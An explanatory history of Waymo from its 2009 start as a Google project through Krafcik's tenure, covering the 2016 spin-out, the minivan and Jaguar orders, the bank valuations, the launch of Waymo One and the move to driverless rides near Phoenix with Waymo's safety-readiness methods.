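# Waymo's 2016 spin-out from Google and John Krafcik's years as chief executive

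## From Google research project to Alphabet company, 2009 to 2016

Waymo is an American company that makes the sensors, computers and software for cars that drive without a person at the wheel. It began in 2009 as a research project inside Google. On 13 December 2016 it became a separate company under Alphabet, the holding company that also owns Google. This is usually called a spin-out, although Alphabet remained the owner and did not distribute or list any shares. John Krafcik, an engineer who had spent most of his career at carmakers, led the project from September 2015 and then the company until April 2021. Google hired him to turn the research into a business. When he arrived, the project's cars drove well under supervision, but it had no product and little support from carmakers.

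Google recruited many of its first engineers from the robot-car races that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, staged in the 2000s. Sebastian Thrun led the team. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, first challenged it to drive ten difficult 100-mile routes in California without human intervention. According to Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020), the team finished the first route in December 2009 and the last in mid-2010. Google made the project public in October 2010. By then its eight cars had driven more than 1,000 miles without human help and more than 140,000 with slight human help, the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2010) reported. A backup driver always sat behind the wheel, according to AP's *Google tests cars that can steer without drivers* (2010).

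### Driving with and without a person at the wheel

Waymo's first safety report, *On the Road to Fully Self-Driving* (2017), describes how the cars work. Before a car drives in a new place, staff build a detailed three-dimensional map of it, including kerbs and lane markers, and the car finds its position by matching its sensor readings to the map. Lidar builds a three-dimensional picture by sending out millions of laser pulses a second and timing their return. Cameras add colour, which matters for traffic lights and school buses, and radar tracks speed and works in rain, fog and snow. Software identifies objects such as cyclists, vans and cones in these readings, estimates the speed and heading of each, and predicts the paths each might take. A planner uses these predictions to choose the car's lane, speed and steering. For example, if roadworks have closed the next lane and a cyclist is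 riding in it, the software should predict that the cyclist will move over, and the planner can slow the car early to leave room.

For nearly all of its early history, the project's cars drove with a safety driver aboard, a trained employee who watches the system and can take over. "Self-driving" includes such cars, while "driverless" refers only to cars on public roads without a safety driver. If the software makes an error, a safety driver may only need to intervene. Without one, the car has to detect its own faults and stop safely, so it needs a second computer and backup steering and brakes. Engineers class a system as Level 4 if it can do all of the driving, including the safe stop, within a set area and set conditions. At Level 3, a human must still be ready to take the wheel.

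In 2012 Google tested a Level 3 system, which drove in a single freeway lane and relied on the driver to take over at a moment's notice. According to *Waymo*, a history by X, the Google research lab that housed the project, employees who commuted in the cars found the trip less tiring. But they also stopped paying attention. Waymo cites this "handoff problem" as part of the reason it gave up on Level 3 and pursued full autonomy, in which the passenger never has to drive.

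### What the project had by 2016

In May 2014 Google announced a plan for 100 cars without steering wheels, pedals or mirrors, since nobody inside would ever drive them (Kopytoff, 2014, *Google to build self-driving car*). The plan produced the Firefly, a rounded two-seater that people compared to a koala. According to Daily Kanban, the Firefly was legally a low-speed vehicle, which exempted it from the safety standards for full-speed cars but limited it to 25 mph and to streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. In November 2015 a motorcycle policeman in Mountain View, California, pulled one over for driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone. On public roads, however, the Firefly usually carried a backup steering wheel and brakes (Korosec, 2016, *Google's Self-Driving Cars Have More Driving Experience Than Any Human*).

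Google never published the programme's cost, but a figure of $1.1 billion for 2009 to the end of 2015 came out by accident in Waymo's later trade-secrets lawsuit against the ride-hailing company Uber. IEEE Spectrum's *Google Has Spent Over $1.1 Billion on Self-Driving Tech* recounts that the dollar amounts in a Waymo financial analyst's deposition were blacked out, except for this one, which appeared in a question from Uber's lawyer. Waymo was using the total to argue for damages, so it had a motive to make it as large as possible. Still, General Motors paid about as much in 2016 for a single start-up, Cruise Automation.

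In October 2016 the fleet passed 2 million miles on public roads, 90% of them on city streets. Korosec reported that the software was also driving more than 3 million miles a day in simulation. That is about 1.1 billion miles a year, which is consistent with the one billion Waymo announced that December, but the 2017 safety report gives 2.5 billion for 2016. Dmitri Dolgov, who by then headed the technical work, said the team had solved the first 90% of the problem within two years and had spent most of its time since on the last 10%, which included construction zones, cyclists' hand signals and emergency vehicles. Google hoped to have a commercial product by 2020.

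### Why Google wanted a car executive

Google announced Krafcik's appointment in September 2015, and he started late that month. Chris Urmson, a veteran of the DARPA races who had led the project since Thrun left in 2013, stayed on to run the technical side.

Krafcik had started out at NUMMI, a factory in Fremont, California, that General Motors and Toyota ran together. He was the first American engineer it hired, according to Just Auto, and he learned Toyota's production methods there. Then, as a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he compared them with other carmakers' methods, visiting 90 car factories in 15 countries. His thesis compared 37 assembly plants. He described Toyota's system as "fragile", because it keeps so little stock in reserve that any fault can stop the line, so each step has to be dependable. *The Industry of Industries in Transition*, the opening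 chapter of the book that grew out of the MIT research, credits him with the name that stuck, "lean production", and defines it as using less of everything than mass production does, including half the human effort.

Krafcik worked at Ford from 1990 to 2004 and was chief engineer for two large sport utility vehicles, the Expedition and the Navigator. He then spent a decade at Hyundai, including five years as head of its US business. After the financial crisis of 2008, he oversaw a program that let buyers return a car if they lost their job within a year, and Hyundai gained sales in a collapsing market. Hyundai nonetheless did not renew his contract at the end of 2013, and he became president of TrueCar, an online car-shopping service. According to Fox Business' *Google Brings in Chief for Self-Driving Cars*, which gives this history, his hiring signaled that Google was serious about the business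 side. Claire Hughes Johnson, a Google veteran, had joined the project in January 2014 to work on business models but left after nine months, partly because the project was still too far from being a business.

The larger trouble was with the carmakers. Fox Business' *Google's Self-Driving Car Quest Now Runs Through -2-*, a Dow Jones report from September 2017, describes it mostly through unnamed insiders. Soon after Google gave a senior Dodge executive a test ride, Dodge ran television advertisements mocking cars from "a search engine company". At a General Motors driving event, a Google employee knocked over cones while showing off by drifting through a turn, and a furious manager threw the team out. Honda's representative in Silicon Valley found Google inflexible and unclear about what it wanted. General Motors later balked at a deal in which it would only supply vehicles, and bought Cruise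 instead. Google was itself undecided. It debated buying the electric-car maker Tesla, and Page reportedly said that "he didn't want to drive a Tesla, he wanted to drive a Larry". Detroit saw the Firefly as the possible start of a rival car company.

Page and Brin concluded that they needed someone with relationships in the industry, but one of the first things Krafcik did was talk them out of the best deal available. When he arrived, Google had been negotiating for months to invest in a Ford electric-car programme in return for thousands of cars, and a press release had already been drafted. Krafcik told the founders that the project would cost too much and take too long, and Google ended the talks. In January 2016 he told car executives in Michigan that Google would be "partnering more and more and more", as IndustryWeek reported. Google made its first agreement with a carmaker that May,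 for 100 Chrysler Pacifica minivans.

### One ride in Austin

On 20 October 2015, within weeks of Krafcik's arrival, Steve Mahan rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a Firefly with no steering wheel or pedals. Mahan, who is legally blind, had ridden in the project's cars before, in 2012 with a test driver and a police escort and in 2014 in a closed car park. This time the 2012 test driver, an engineer, watched from the pavement. The car took Mahan from a park to a doctor's office. On the way it dealt with four-way stops, a school bus, a pedestrian with a pushchair and left turns across oncoming traffic, according to Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016). Google kept the ride quiet for more than a year, as KERA News' *Ghost Ride* (2016) noted.

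Google engineer Nathaniel Fairfield said that in early 2015 the cars began to drive for longer and longer without human intervention, according to The Washington Post's *Blind man sets out alone in Google's driverless car* (2016). He said the company then spent six months scrutinising their performance before it let Mahan ride alone. So the ride is good evidence that a driverless trip through ordinary traffic was possible, and that a company with a great deal to lose was willing to risk its reputation on one.

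Mahan's ride is almost no evidence of how often such a trip would go wrong. A car that failed nine times in ten would still have one chance in ten of completing a single trip, and Google had picked the route and the day. The project's total mileage was also too small to settle the question. Americans drove about 3 trillion miles in 2016 and 37,461 people died on the roads, roughly one death for every 80 million miles. The fleet had driven 2 million miles, nearly all with someone ready to take the wheel. Google seems to have understood this, since the cars went straight back to testing with safety drivers and covered another million miles that way. In June 2017, Waymo's *From post-it note to prototype* (2017) still described Mahan's ride as the "first and only" one of its kind.

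When the company announced itself in December 2016, it called the Austin trip "the signal" that it could begin to turn from basic technical work towards launching a business. That is probably true but incomplete, because the idea of a separate company predated the trip. When Google hired Krafcik in September 2015, its spokeswoman was already calling the project a good candidate to become an Alphabet company.

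### The engineers who left

Between the ride and the announcement, the project lost much of its senior staff. Anthony Levandowski and three other former Google engineers started Otto, a self-driving truck company, early in 2016, and Uber bought it that August for a reported $680 million. Urmson resigned on 5 August after seven and a half years. Bryan Salesky later started Argo AI, in which Ford invested $1 billion.

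CNN (2016) noted that all sides described Urmson's exit as amicable, but the New York Times reported that he was unhappy with the project's direction. According to SiliconANGLE's *Tech lead, two others leave Google's self-driving car unit* (2016), the Times also reported that he had argued with Page about it. Jalopnik's *Google's Self-Driving Unit Is Now Its Own Company Called Waymo* quotes a Wired passage that attributes his exit to Krafcik's leadership. None of these accounts is supported by a statement from Urmson himself, and they could all be true.

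Money is the best-documented reason early team members left. Since 2010 Google had set aside bonuses and equity for them and multiplied these awards by a factor that rose with the project's estimated value. The scheme rewarded milestones, and it paid out in late 2015, when the project's goal, a public service, was still years off. One person's awards from four years grew sixteenfold, and some people received millions, according to a February 2017 Bloomberg report in The Independent. Several veterans no longer needed the job. The same report mentions frustration with the slow pace, doubts about Krafcik and the wish to found a company. The payouts probably made it easier to leave for any of these reasons.

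### A company that builds the driver

Waymo named four uses for its technology in the announcement of 13 December 2016: personal cars, ride-sharing, logistics, and the "last mile" between public transport and a passenger's door. It did not choose among them, but it did decide to leave carmaking to other companies. "We're in the business of making better drivers," Krafcik told reporters. *Google's autonomous car spin-off*, in The Christian Science Monitor, cited analysts who thought this sensible. Carmakers already had factories and distribution, and building cars takes a lot of capital under heavy regulation for margins of less than 4%, compared with 38% at Alphabet.

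The choice meant giving up the plan to build a car without a steering wheel. *Google May Have Stopped Working on Its Own Self-Driving Car* (Brown, 2016) summarised a report in The Information that Page and Alphabet's finance chief, Ruth Porat, had decided that building such a car was impractical, while Brin wanted to go ahead. Waymo later maintained that it had never meant to mass-produce the Firefly. That may well be true, but the founders were less settled about building cars than it suggests. Krafcik said that the goal was still to remove the human from the driving, even if the vehicles kept a wheel and brake pedal because regulators required them.

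It was less clear how Waymo would earn money. In *Google's Self-Driving Car Project Is Now Waymo, An Alphabet Company*, Korosec (2016) saw a turn towards licensing the technology to carmakers and ride-hailing firms. On the same day, Bloomberg reported that Waymo planned its own ride service in Chrysler minivans, perhaps by the end of 2017. These are different businesses, since a ride service may compete with the customers a licensing business depends on.

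Waymo left the research lab and became a company with its own chief executive, responsibility for its own budget and more freedom to make deals. Outsiders saw little of that budget because Alphabet continued to report Waymo's costs within Other Bets, the line in its accounts that groups the businesses outside Google. Alphabet still owned and funded Waymo. According to DW's *Google's new car company* (2016), Krafcik said that Waymo would keep Alphabet's infrastructure and resources, yet "we also have this feeling like we are a venture backed startup". That may be a fair description of the mood, but Waymo was funded differently. A venture-backed start-up has to persuade outside investors to put a price on it every year or two, and it closes if they refuse, whereas Waymo's only backer was its parent. The spin-out also made Waymo's pay less like a start-up's, replacing the old multiplier scheme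 with a more uniform system.

Brad Templeton, who had joined the project in 2010, still thought the change mattered. In *Google car is now Waymo*, a post on his blog 4brad, he argued that a start-up can take risks that a unit of a giant corporation cannot, and that Google took six years to let someone ride alone partly because of its size. Within months of its founding, Otto had filmed a truck on a Nevada highway with nobody behind the wheel, though with employees in and around it. Templeton's explanation can only be partial, because by Fairfield's account the cars were not close to ready before 2015. His argument also depends on a company owned by Alphabet behaving like a small one, even though Alphabet would still bear the consequences of a serious crash.

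## Minivans, partners and a $175 billion estimate, 2017 to 2018

By December 2016 Waymo had decided not to build cars, so it needed a carmaker that would adapt one. Google had earlier put its equipment on Toyota Priuses and Lexus sport utility vehicles, according to Business Insider's *Waymo could be worth $175 billion*. In May 2016 Google turned to Fiat Chrysler Automobiles (FCA) for the Pacifica Hybrid, a plug-in minivan. FCA (2016) called the collaboration the first of its kind and said its engineers would work alongside Google's to build the self-driving system into the minivan. Two years later Waymo owned 600 of these minivans and had agreements for up to 82,000 more vehicles, and one bank thought the company could be worth $175 billion.

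### How the minivan came together

FCA was to design and engineer about 100 minivans specifically for Google's technology, while Google was to supply and install the sensors and computers. According to IHS Automotive, engineers from both companies shared a site in southeastern Michigan, where they worked on integrating this equipment into the minivans.

A self-driving minivan needs changes to the vehicle itself as well as added sensors. For example, the computer can brake only if the van's brakes accept electronic commands. Waymo (2017) explained that the finished minivans also had the backup systems a driverless car needs, including a second power supply. Hawkins reported in *Waymo is first to put fully self-driving cars on US roads* that Waymo made its own sensors to depend less on suppliers. The lasers could detect objects up to 300 metres away.

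FCA delivered the first 100 minivans in the second half of 2016 and another 500 in 2017, according to Michigan Public (2018). Korosec (2017) reported that Waymo was also talking to Honda about a similar arrangement, in which Honda could provide modified vehicles for the test fleet.

### Lyft, Avis and the Uber lawsuit

In May 2017 Waymo agreed to a pilot with Lyft, the second-largest American ride-hailing company, to test self-driving cars on Lyft's platform. Neither company disclosed the pilot's scale or named a city, according to a Forbes article on the blog These Goddamn Self-Driving Cars, *Morgan Stanley Sees A $70 Billion Self-Driving Startup In Alphabet's Waymo* (2017). That October Alphabet led a $1 billion investment in Lyft.

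The car-rental company Avis became a partner in June 2017, and its shares jumped on the news, Fortune reported. AutoNation, a chain of car dealers, serviced the Phoenix minivans, according to The Robot Report. In July 2018 Waymo extended both partnerships and added Walmart, a hotel brand and a shopping-centre owner. Walmart offered a discount on groceries to people who ordered online and rode to the shop in a Waymo car. A Waymo spokesperson told Quartz that all five companies were paying for their customers' rides. Avis was therefore bringing Waymo passengers and a little revenue by then.

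Waymo was in court with Uber, which had bought Anthony Levandowski's truck company, Otto. Waymo accused Levandowski of taking trade secrets when he left Google. The case went to trial in February 2018, and Uber settled after a few days for about $245 million of its own shares, according to Business Insider. That is less than a quarter of the $1.1 billion Google had spent on the project by the end of 2015. Relations between the two companies soon improved. At the end of May, Uber's chief executive reportedly said that Uber was talking to Waymo about putting Waymo's cars on its service, according to AFP's *Waymo adds 62,000 vehicles for autonomous taxi service* (2018).

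### Minivans without a safety driver

On 7 November 2017 Krafcik told the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, that Waymo's minivans were driving in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, with nobody in the driver's seat. Hawkins reported that they had been doing so since mid-October. Waymo wrote "starting now" in its announcement, which would mean November. The company probably began quietly and saved the news for the conference. If Hawkins is right, the tests had already begun when Krafcik showed reporters around Waymo's test track in California at the end of October and declined to tell them when such tests would start.

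Korosec (2017) reported in *Google's Waymo Is Launching a Driverless Ride-Hailing Service* that about 100 minivans were driving this way, though Waymo mentioned only "a subset of our fleet". They stayed within an area of about 100 square miles, which Waymo planned to expand to about 600. Said (2017) noted in *Look, Ma, No Driver! Waymo Robot Cars In Arizona Go Fully Autonomous* that a Waymo employee still rode in the back seat. From there, the employee could watch the car but not take the wheel.

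"This wasn't just a one-time ride or a demo," Krafcik said. Steve Mahan's trip through Austin two years earlier had been a one-time ride, on a single route and day that Google picked. Michael Ramsey, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, compared the step to landing on the moon and thought it moved Waymo from research into business.

Outsiders had little way of judging how well the cars drove. Chandler's flat roads, street grid and mild weather make driving easier for software. Hawkins pointed out that Arizona, unlike California, did not require companies to disclose crashes or how many times a human had to take over. Waymo's cars had driven 3.5 million miles on public roads by then, nearly all with a safety driver, but that was too few to show whether they were safer than human drivers. John Simpson of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog told Said that "when things go wrong with a robot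 car, you kill people," and objected to any testing on the public.

### A launch date and a fleet to go with it

In Lisbon Krafcik promised a ride service for the public but gave no date. By late January 2018 Waymo had said the service would open in Phoenix that year. In the same week FCA agreed to supply "thousands" more minivans, though Waymo declined to say how many, according to Korosec (2018), in *Fiat Chrysler Is Ramping up Production on 'Thousands' of Self-Driving Minivans*. In March Waymo began giving rides without a safety driver to some of its "early riders", Phoenix-area residents who had been trying out the cars since April 2017.

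On 18 March a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle in a street in Tempe, another Phoenix suburb. Uber's cars there had backup drivers, so the crash also showed that having a person at the wheel does not guarantee safety. Uber suspended its tests. AFP reported that Krafcik publicly contended the accident would not have happened with Waymo's technology. He may have been right about that situation, and a re-enactment on the test track could have supported him, but it would not have shown that Waymo's cars would kill fewer people overall.

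Nine days after the crash, as GearBrain noted, Waymo announced an order for up to 20,000 electric Jaguar I-Paces. Jaguar Land Rover (2018) expected to build them in the first two years of production, and they were to join Waymo's driverless fleet from 2020. The I-Pace started at $69,500, according to Fortune (2018), so 20,000 of them would have cost about $1.4 billion at list price, before Waymo added any equipment. Waymo would presumably have paid less per car for such a large order.

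Waymo's *Meet our newest self-driving vehicle* (2018) put the capacity of the 20,000-car fleet at about a million trips "in a typical day". That is 50 trips per car, or one every 29 minutes around the clock. But electric cars have to charge, and demand drops at night. A car working 16 hours would have 19 minutes per trip, including the drive to the next passenger. A fleet might manage this on short city rides with customers always waiting nearby, but those conditions would not be typical. Jaguar more accurately described the million trips as "potential".

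The largest order came on 31 May 2018, when FCA (2018) announced that "up to 62,000" more Pacifica minivans would join Waymo's fleet, with deliveries starting late that year. The announcement's wording did not specify a minimum. Waymo did not disclose the terms or say when FCA would complete the order, according to *Waymo Has Ordered Way Mo' Self-Driving Chrysler Minivans* (Korosec, 2018). FCA had delivered 600 by then. WardsAuto called the order a 100-fold increase, but that would be true only if Waymo bought all 62,000.

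FCA and Waymo also began discussing a licence that would let FCA put Waymo's technology in cars it sold to the public. Waymo had never before disclosed such talks with a carmaker. It stressed that the talks were at an early stage and that any licence would be non-exclusive, so it could offer the same technology to FCA's competitors. Licensing remained a second business for later. Waymo had already said it was putting shared fleets first because more people could use the technology sooner that way than if they had to buy a car.

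In the announcement of the 62,000 minivans, Krafcik looked forward to "the launch of our driverless service", which was still due in 2018. Waymo opened a service called Waymo One that December (Waymo, 2018), but with safety drivers in the cars.

### How Morgan Stanley reached $70 billion

Waymo had hardly any revenue in these years. Early riders travelled free, according to Williams in *Waymo Said To Be Valued At $150 Billion*, and the partners only began paying for rides in mid-2018. Banks still estimated what the company might one day be worth, to guide buyers of Alphabet's shares, but nobody bought a stake in Waymo at those valuations. On the day of the 62,000-minivan announcement, by contrast, Japan's SoftBank agreed to invest $2.25 billion in Waymo's rival Cruise, which General Motors owned.

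In May 2017, a week after the Lyft deal, Morgan Stanley analysts Brian Nowak and Adam Jonas valued Waymo at $70 billion. Shen (2017), in *Google Might Be Sitting on a $70 Billion Rival to Uber*, noted that this was more than General Motors, Ford or Tesla was worth at the time. Ausick (2017), in *Is Google's Waymo Really Worth $70 Billion?*, quotes the bank's assumptions. By 2030 Waymo would have about 3 million cars on the road, each driving about 65,000 miles a year, for a total of 195 billion miles, which the bank estimated was about 1% of all driving in the world. At $1.25 a mile, Waymo would take in about $244 billion a year, more than twice Alphabet's 2017 revenue.

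Ausick suspected that the bank's figure of 65,000 miles per car was a misprint for 6,500. But at 6,500 miles the fleet would cover only a tenth of 1% of the world's driving, so 65,000 must be right. That is 178 miles a day, which is reasonable for a busy taxi. The size of the fleet is much harder to believe, because 3 million cars is 5,000 times the 600 minivans that Waymo had at the end of 2017.

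The analysts were more cautious about profit. They expected no operating profit before 2022 and a margin of about 8% by 2030, similar to a car-rental company's, according to CNN's *Google's Waymo worth more than GM, Tesla and Uber?* (2017). CNN also raised a possible conflict of interest. The analysts thought Waymo was the most likely of Alphabet's smaller businesses to become independent, and banks like Morgan Stanley earn fees when a company lists its shares. Alphabet's finance chief, Ruth Porat, had held the same job at Morgan Stanley. The bank replied that it had held no talks with Alphabet about such a move.

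### From $70 billion to $175 billion

In August 2018 Morgan Stanley raised its estimate of Waymo's value to $175 billion. Williams reported that ride-hailing accounted for about $80 billion of this. Eschaton's *Everybody's Working On It* (2018) quotes a press report that trucking and delivery could account for as much as $90 billion. That would leave about $5 billion for licensing.

Half of the estimate therefore depended on moving goods, which Waymo had barely begun to do. It had self-driving trucks near Atlanta, but they carried freight for a Google data centre. The bank argued that shops pay roughly $4 to $5 per local delivery and would switch to self-driving vehicles once those cost less, according to Bisnow's *Morgan Stanley Says Google's Waymo Autonomous Vehicles Will Have A Big Impact*. The argument is sensible but leaves out the need for someone to carry the parcel from the kerb to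 the door when the van has no driver.

The forecast ran to 2040, when Waymo would have revenue of $724 billion and an operating profit of $92 billion, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomous Ridesharing Network Worth 10% Of Waymo, Morgan Stanley Claims* (2018). The $175 billion makes sense as Waymo's value in 2018, because investors count distant profits for less than present ones. At a discount of, say, 10% a year, $175 billion in 2018 is equivalent to $1.4 trillion in 2040, or about 15 times that year's profit. CleanTechnica took the $175 billion to be Waymo's value in 2040, which cannot be right, since a buyer would then pay less than two years' profit for the company.

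Because profits were so far away, the estimate was very sensitive to delay. At the same 10% discount rate, a three-year delay would remove a quarter of the value. In September 2019 Nowak cut the figure to $105 billion, saying the bank had underestimated how long safety drivers would stay in the cars, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo valuation slashed on autonomous vehicle tech delays* (2019).

When Morgan Stanley's Nowak raised his target price for Alphabet's shares on 29 August 2018, he included Waymo at $45 billion, about a quarter of the $175 billion estimate, Investor's Business Daily's *Google-Parent Alphabet Gets Price-Target Hike On Waymo Prospects* (2018) reported. He expected the launch at the end of the year to persuade investors of the rest. That same week, The Information reported that Waymo's cars had trouble with turns, groups of people and merging into highway traffic. Business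 Insider's *Alphabet could surge 20%* (2018), citing the same report, added that human drivers were regularly taking over.

In 2015, Jonas estimated that a future Tesla ride service could be worth as much as $244 per Tesla share. By September 2018 the estimate had fallen to $95, according to Dey in *Tesla's RoboTaxi Worth a Fraction of Waymo, Morgan Stanley Says*. Tesla had still not opened such a service.

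### The other banks

Other banks valued Waymo at less than half of $175 billion. Evercore estimated $65 billion in August 2018, based on ride-hailing alone, and warned of "unknown unknowns", according to *This Valuation Says Google's Waymo Unit Is Worth More Than Tesla* (Barron's, 2018). Evercore's analysts thought Waymo could charge 25% less than Uber and so attract many new riders. UBS estimated $75 billion that December, with a range of $25 billion to $135 billion, according to *Waymo Could Hit $114 Billion In Revenue By 2030* (Chowdhry, 2018).

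Bank of America also valued Waymo at $75 billion in September 2018. It forecast up to 600,000 vehicles and $50 billion of revenue by 2029, with margins eventually reaching about 25%, according to Benzinga's *Waymo's Path To $50B In Annual Revenue*. This does little to support Morgan Stanley's original $70 billion estimate, because the two banks reached similar totals from different assumptions. Both expected a car to bring in a little over $80,000 a year, but Morgan Stanley expected five times as many cars and Bank of America expected a profit margin three times as high, differences that largely cancelled out.

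Some of the forecasts also relied on Waymo's own announcements. 24/7 Wall St. (2018) quotes an analyst's note, apparently Bank of America's, that assumed "over 80,000 vehicles deployed by 2023". The analysts based that figure on the maximum size of the FCA and Jaguar orders, though they acknowledged that Waymo had not yet set out a plan for deploying its fleet.

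## A delayed driverless service and the first outside investors, December 2018 to 2020

Waymo opened its ride service, Waymo One, on 5 December 2018, keeping its promise to launch that year. But only a few hundred people could use it, and safety drivers rode with them. It took Waymo nearly two more years to offer the public rides without safety drivers. In the meantime, Morgan Stanley cut its estimate of Waymo's value by 40%, and outside investors bought shares in the company for the first time.

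### The launch near Phoenix

Waymo One ran in parts of the suburbs of Chandler, Tempe, Mesa and Gilbert. Its first customers came from the early rider programme. They could call a minivan through an app at any hour. Before they accepted a trip, the app showed an estimated price based on factors such as time and distance. Waymo (2018) did not say what a typical ride would cost. A van could carry three adults and a child.

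The early rider programme continued as a test group alongside the paid service. Waymo had already given some early riders driverless rides, and expected these to "gradually come to Waymo One". For the time being, every Waymo One ride would have a safety driver, according to Automotive Fleet's *Waymo Rolls Out First Phase of Commercial Autonomous Ride-Hailing* (2018). In Robohub's *Waymo soft launches in Phoenix, but…* (2018), Brad Templeton, the former project member, called this "quite a step down from what was anticipated, though for sensible reasons". He was not sure that the service differed from what early riders already had.

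Waymo probably used the safety drivers because it did not yet trust the software across the whole area. Its stated reason was "riders' comfort and convenience", but that can hardly have been the main one, since these customers knew the cars well and some had already ridden without a driver. Two papers Waymo published in October 2020 indicate how little driverless experience it had. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) puts its driverless total at 74,000 miles by the end of September 2020. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) counts 65,000 driverless miles around Phoenix since January 2019. That leaves at most 9,000 from before 2019, by which time the fleet had driven more than 10 million miles in all.

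### Krafcik on the limits of the technology

Krafcik had lowered expectations three weeks before the launch. On 13 November he told a Wall Street Journal conference that self-driving cars would not be ubiquitous for decades, according to Bloomberg News' *Self-driving cars won't be the norm for decades* (2018). He did not expect them to work in all weather, or without some "user interaction". The Auto Channel's *Autonomous cars won't ever be able to drive in all conditions* (2018) quoted him saying "autonomy always will have some constraints".

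Chesterton, in *True autonomous cars will never work*, took this to mean that Level 5 might never arrive. Level 5 means a car can drive itself anywhere, in any conditions a human could manage. But Waymo was only aiming for Level 4, and a taxi service in dry suburbs needed nothing that Krafcik had ruled out, so the headlines made his remarks sound like more of a retreat than they were. His remarks are harder to reconcile with the orders for up to 82,000 vehicles, because Waymo would have needed many cities, including some with snow, to keep that many busy.

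Krafcik also described how slow the work had been. Waymo took seven years to put its first driverless cars on the road, a couple more to send out a small fleet, and another year to reach 100 cars. In October 2020 he said it had taken two years to get three cars running driverless in Phoenix at the same time, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Begins Fully Driverless Rides for All Arizona Customers*. If he was counting from Steve Mahan's ride in Austin in 2015, Waymo had three driverless cars on the road at once in late 2017, when Korosec reported about 100. If Waymo did have 100 by late 2018, they had averaged no more than 90 driverless miles each.

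### What residents and riders saw

The Information's August 2018 report on the vans' trouble with turns and merging relied on five unnamed sources and on local residents. Jalopnik's *Google's Self-Driving Cars Have Trouble With Basic Driving Tasks* said the vans sometimes failed to interpret the red and green lights that control traffic entering a freeway. More than a dozen residents who often encountered the vans complained of sudden moves or stops, according to BGR. Several said "I hate them", Templeton wrote in Robohub's *Waymo’s left turns frustrate other drivers* (2018).

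Many of the complaints concerned a single left turn near Waymo's Chandler base, where the vans hesitated. The turn was unprotected, with no green arrow to hold back oncoming traffic, so the driver had to judge when a gap was long enough. According to Futurism, Michael Richardson, an early rider who used the service in September and October 2018, also said that it mostly worked but occasionally had trouble with left turns and lane changes. Waymo replied that its cars made unprotected left turns regularly, but that on high-speed roads these were among the hardest manoeuvres in driving and it would be cautious.

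The Truth About Cars' *Work in Progress* (2018) describes a stakeout of the vans around the time of the launch. One van stopped short of an intersection while a car skidded to a halt in the middle of it. Another broke off a freeway merge to avoid an aggressive driver. Both were good decisions, but Waymo would not say whether the software or the safety driver had made them.

None of these accounts gives a rate of errors, and people annoyed by a car are more likely to talk to a reporter. Still, residents, riders and the unnamed sources all named the same manoeuvres, so the weakness was probably real.

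### Taking the safety drivers out

Waymo has used "first" for several events. It called Mahan's 2015 trip the world's first ride in a self-driving car on public roads. It also called Waymo One the first public self-driving ride-hailing service, although Waymo One began with safety drivers. Waymo gave its first regular driverless rides to the early riders, who had signed agreements not to talk about the rides.

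Transport Topics dates these rides from the summer of 2019. Engadget's *Waymo is close to offering autonomous rides with no backup driver* (2019) reported that Waymo emailed its early riders that October to say that "completely driverless" cars were on the way and that they might get one "soon". PYMNTS's *Waymo Says ‘Completely Driverless’ Minivans Coming To AZ* reported that the email went to more than 400 people, while Waymo One had roughly 1,000 users. Perhaps a few people rode over the summer and Waymo then widened the group. By early 2020 Waymo was giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week, of which 5% to 10%, or between 50 and 200, were driverless.

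In March 2020 the pandemic made it risky for passengers to share a van with a safety driver. Waymo paused all trips except driverless ones, according to Transport Topics. It may have paused those for a time too, since its October announcement linked to an explanation of how it was "resuming" its rider services.

On 8 October 2020 Waymo opened driverless rides to all existing Waymo One customers, who had numbered about 1,500 before the pause. They could now bring friends and post about their trips. New customers were to follow within weeks, and Waymo (2020) later added a note that anyone in the United States could download the app and hail a ride in the area. The service had more than 300 minivans but covered only about 50 square miles, half the area Waymo had served with safety drivers. Waymo planned to expand the area by bringing back safety drivers for some rides once it had fitted barriers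 between the front and back seats.

### How Waymo decided that a car was ready

There was no accepted test for when a car is safe enough to drive alone, as Webb and colleagues acknowledged, so Waymo combined several of its own. Some of these tests covered the vehicle's backup systems. A van with a minor fault might drive itself to a side street and park, but after a total failure it would simply brake.

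Judging the software was harder. Waymo ran it through thousands of simulated emergencies in which only immediate braking or steering would prevent a crash. It then compared the results with those of a model of a human driver, whose reaction time and braking were drawn from recordings of real driving.

Waymo also estimated what would happen if it removed the safety drivers from a particular area. It either replayed recordings of past drives with the new software in control, or let the software drive on real roads with a safety driver and simulated only the moments after the safety driver took over. Suppose a van slows for a pedestrian near a crossing, and the safety driver sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. Engineers feed the van's sensor recordings back into the software to see what it would have done alone. It might have braked much harder. The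 recorded car behind did not brake, so in a simple replay it would hit the van. Its driver would presumably have reacted, so the engineers replace the recorded car with a model of a human driver and see whether a collision still occurs.

Waymo then compared the resulting crash rates with those of a typical safe human driver. It considered the driving test for new drivers too easy a standard and did not want to measure the software only against people who were drunk, tired or distracted. It adjusted the comparison to local conditions and gave the most weight to severe crashes. It also measured how often the cars obeyed traffic rules and completed their trips.

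Waymo judged the evidence as a whole, rather than by a single score, against a standard from car engineering, the "absence of unreasonable risk". It referred the most important safety questions to a board of executives from its safety, engineering and product teams. If the evidence met the standard, Waymo started with a few cars in a small area. Remote staff could respond when a car requested information, about a closed road for example, but could not drive it.

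This is a careful procedure, but outsiders could not check how strictly Waymo applied it because the company did not publish its scenarios, metrics or pass marks. The board's members were also Waymo executives, and the company still wanted to open the driverless service it had planned for 2018.

### The record on public roads

Schwall and colleagues reported every contact between a Waymo van and anything else during 6.1 million miles with safety drivers in 2019 and 65,000 driverless miles between January 2019 and September 2020. Their total of 47 includes contacts that, according to simulation, would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over.

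| Expected severity | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| At least a 10% chance of minor injury, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| At least a 10% chance of minor injury, airbag in either vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| Severe or life-threatening injury | 0 | 0 |

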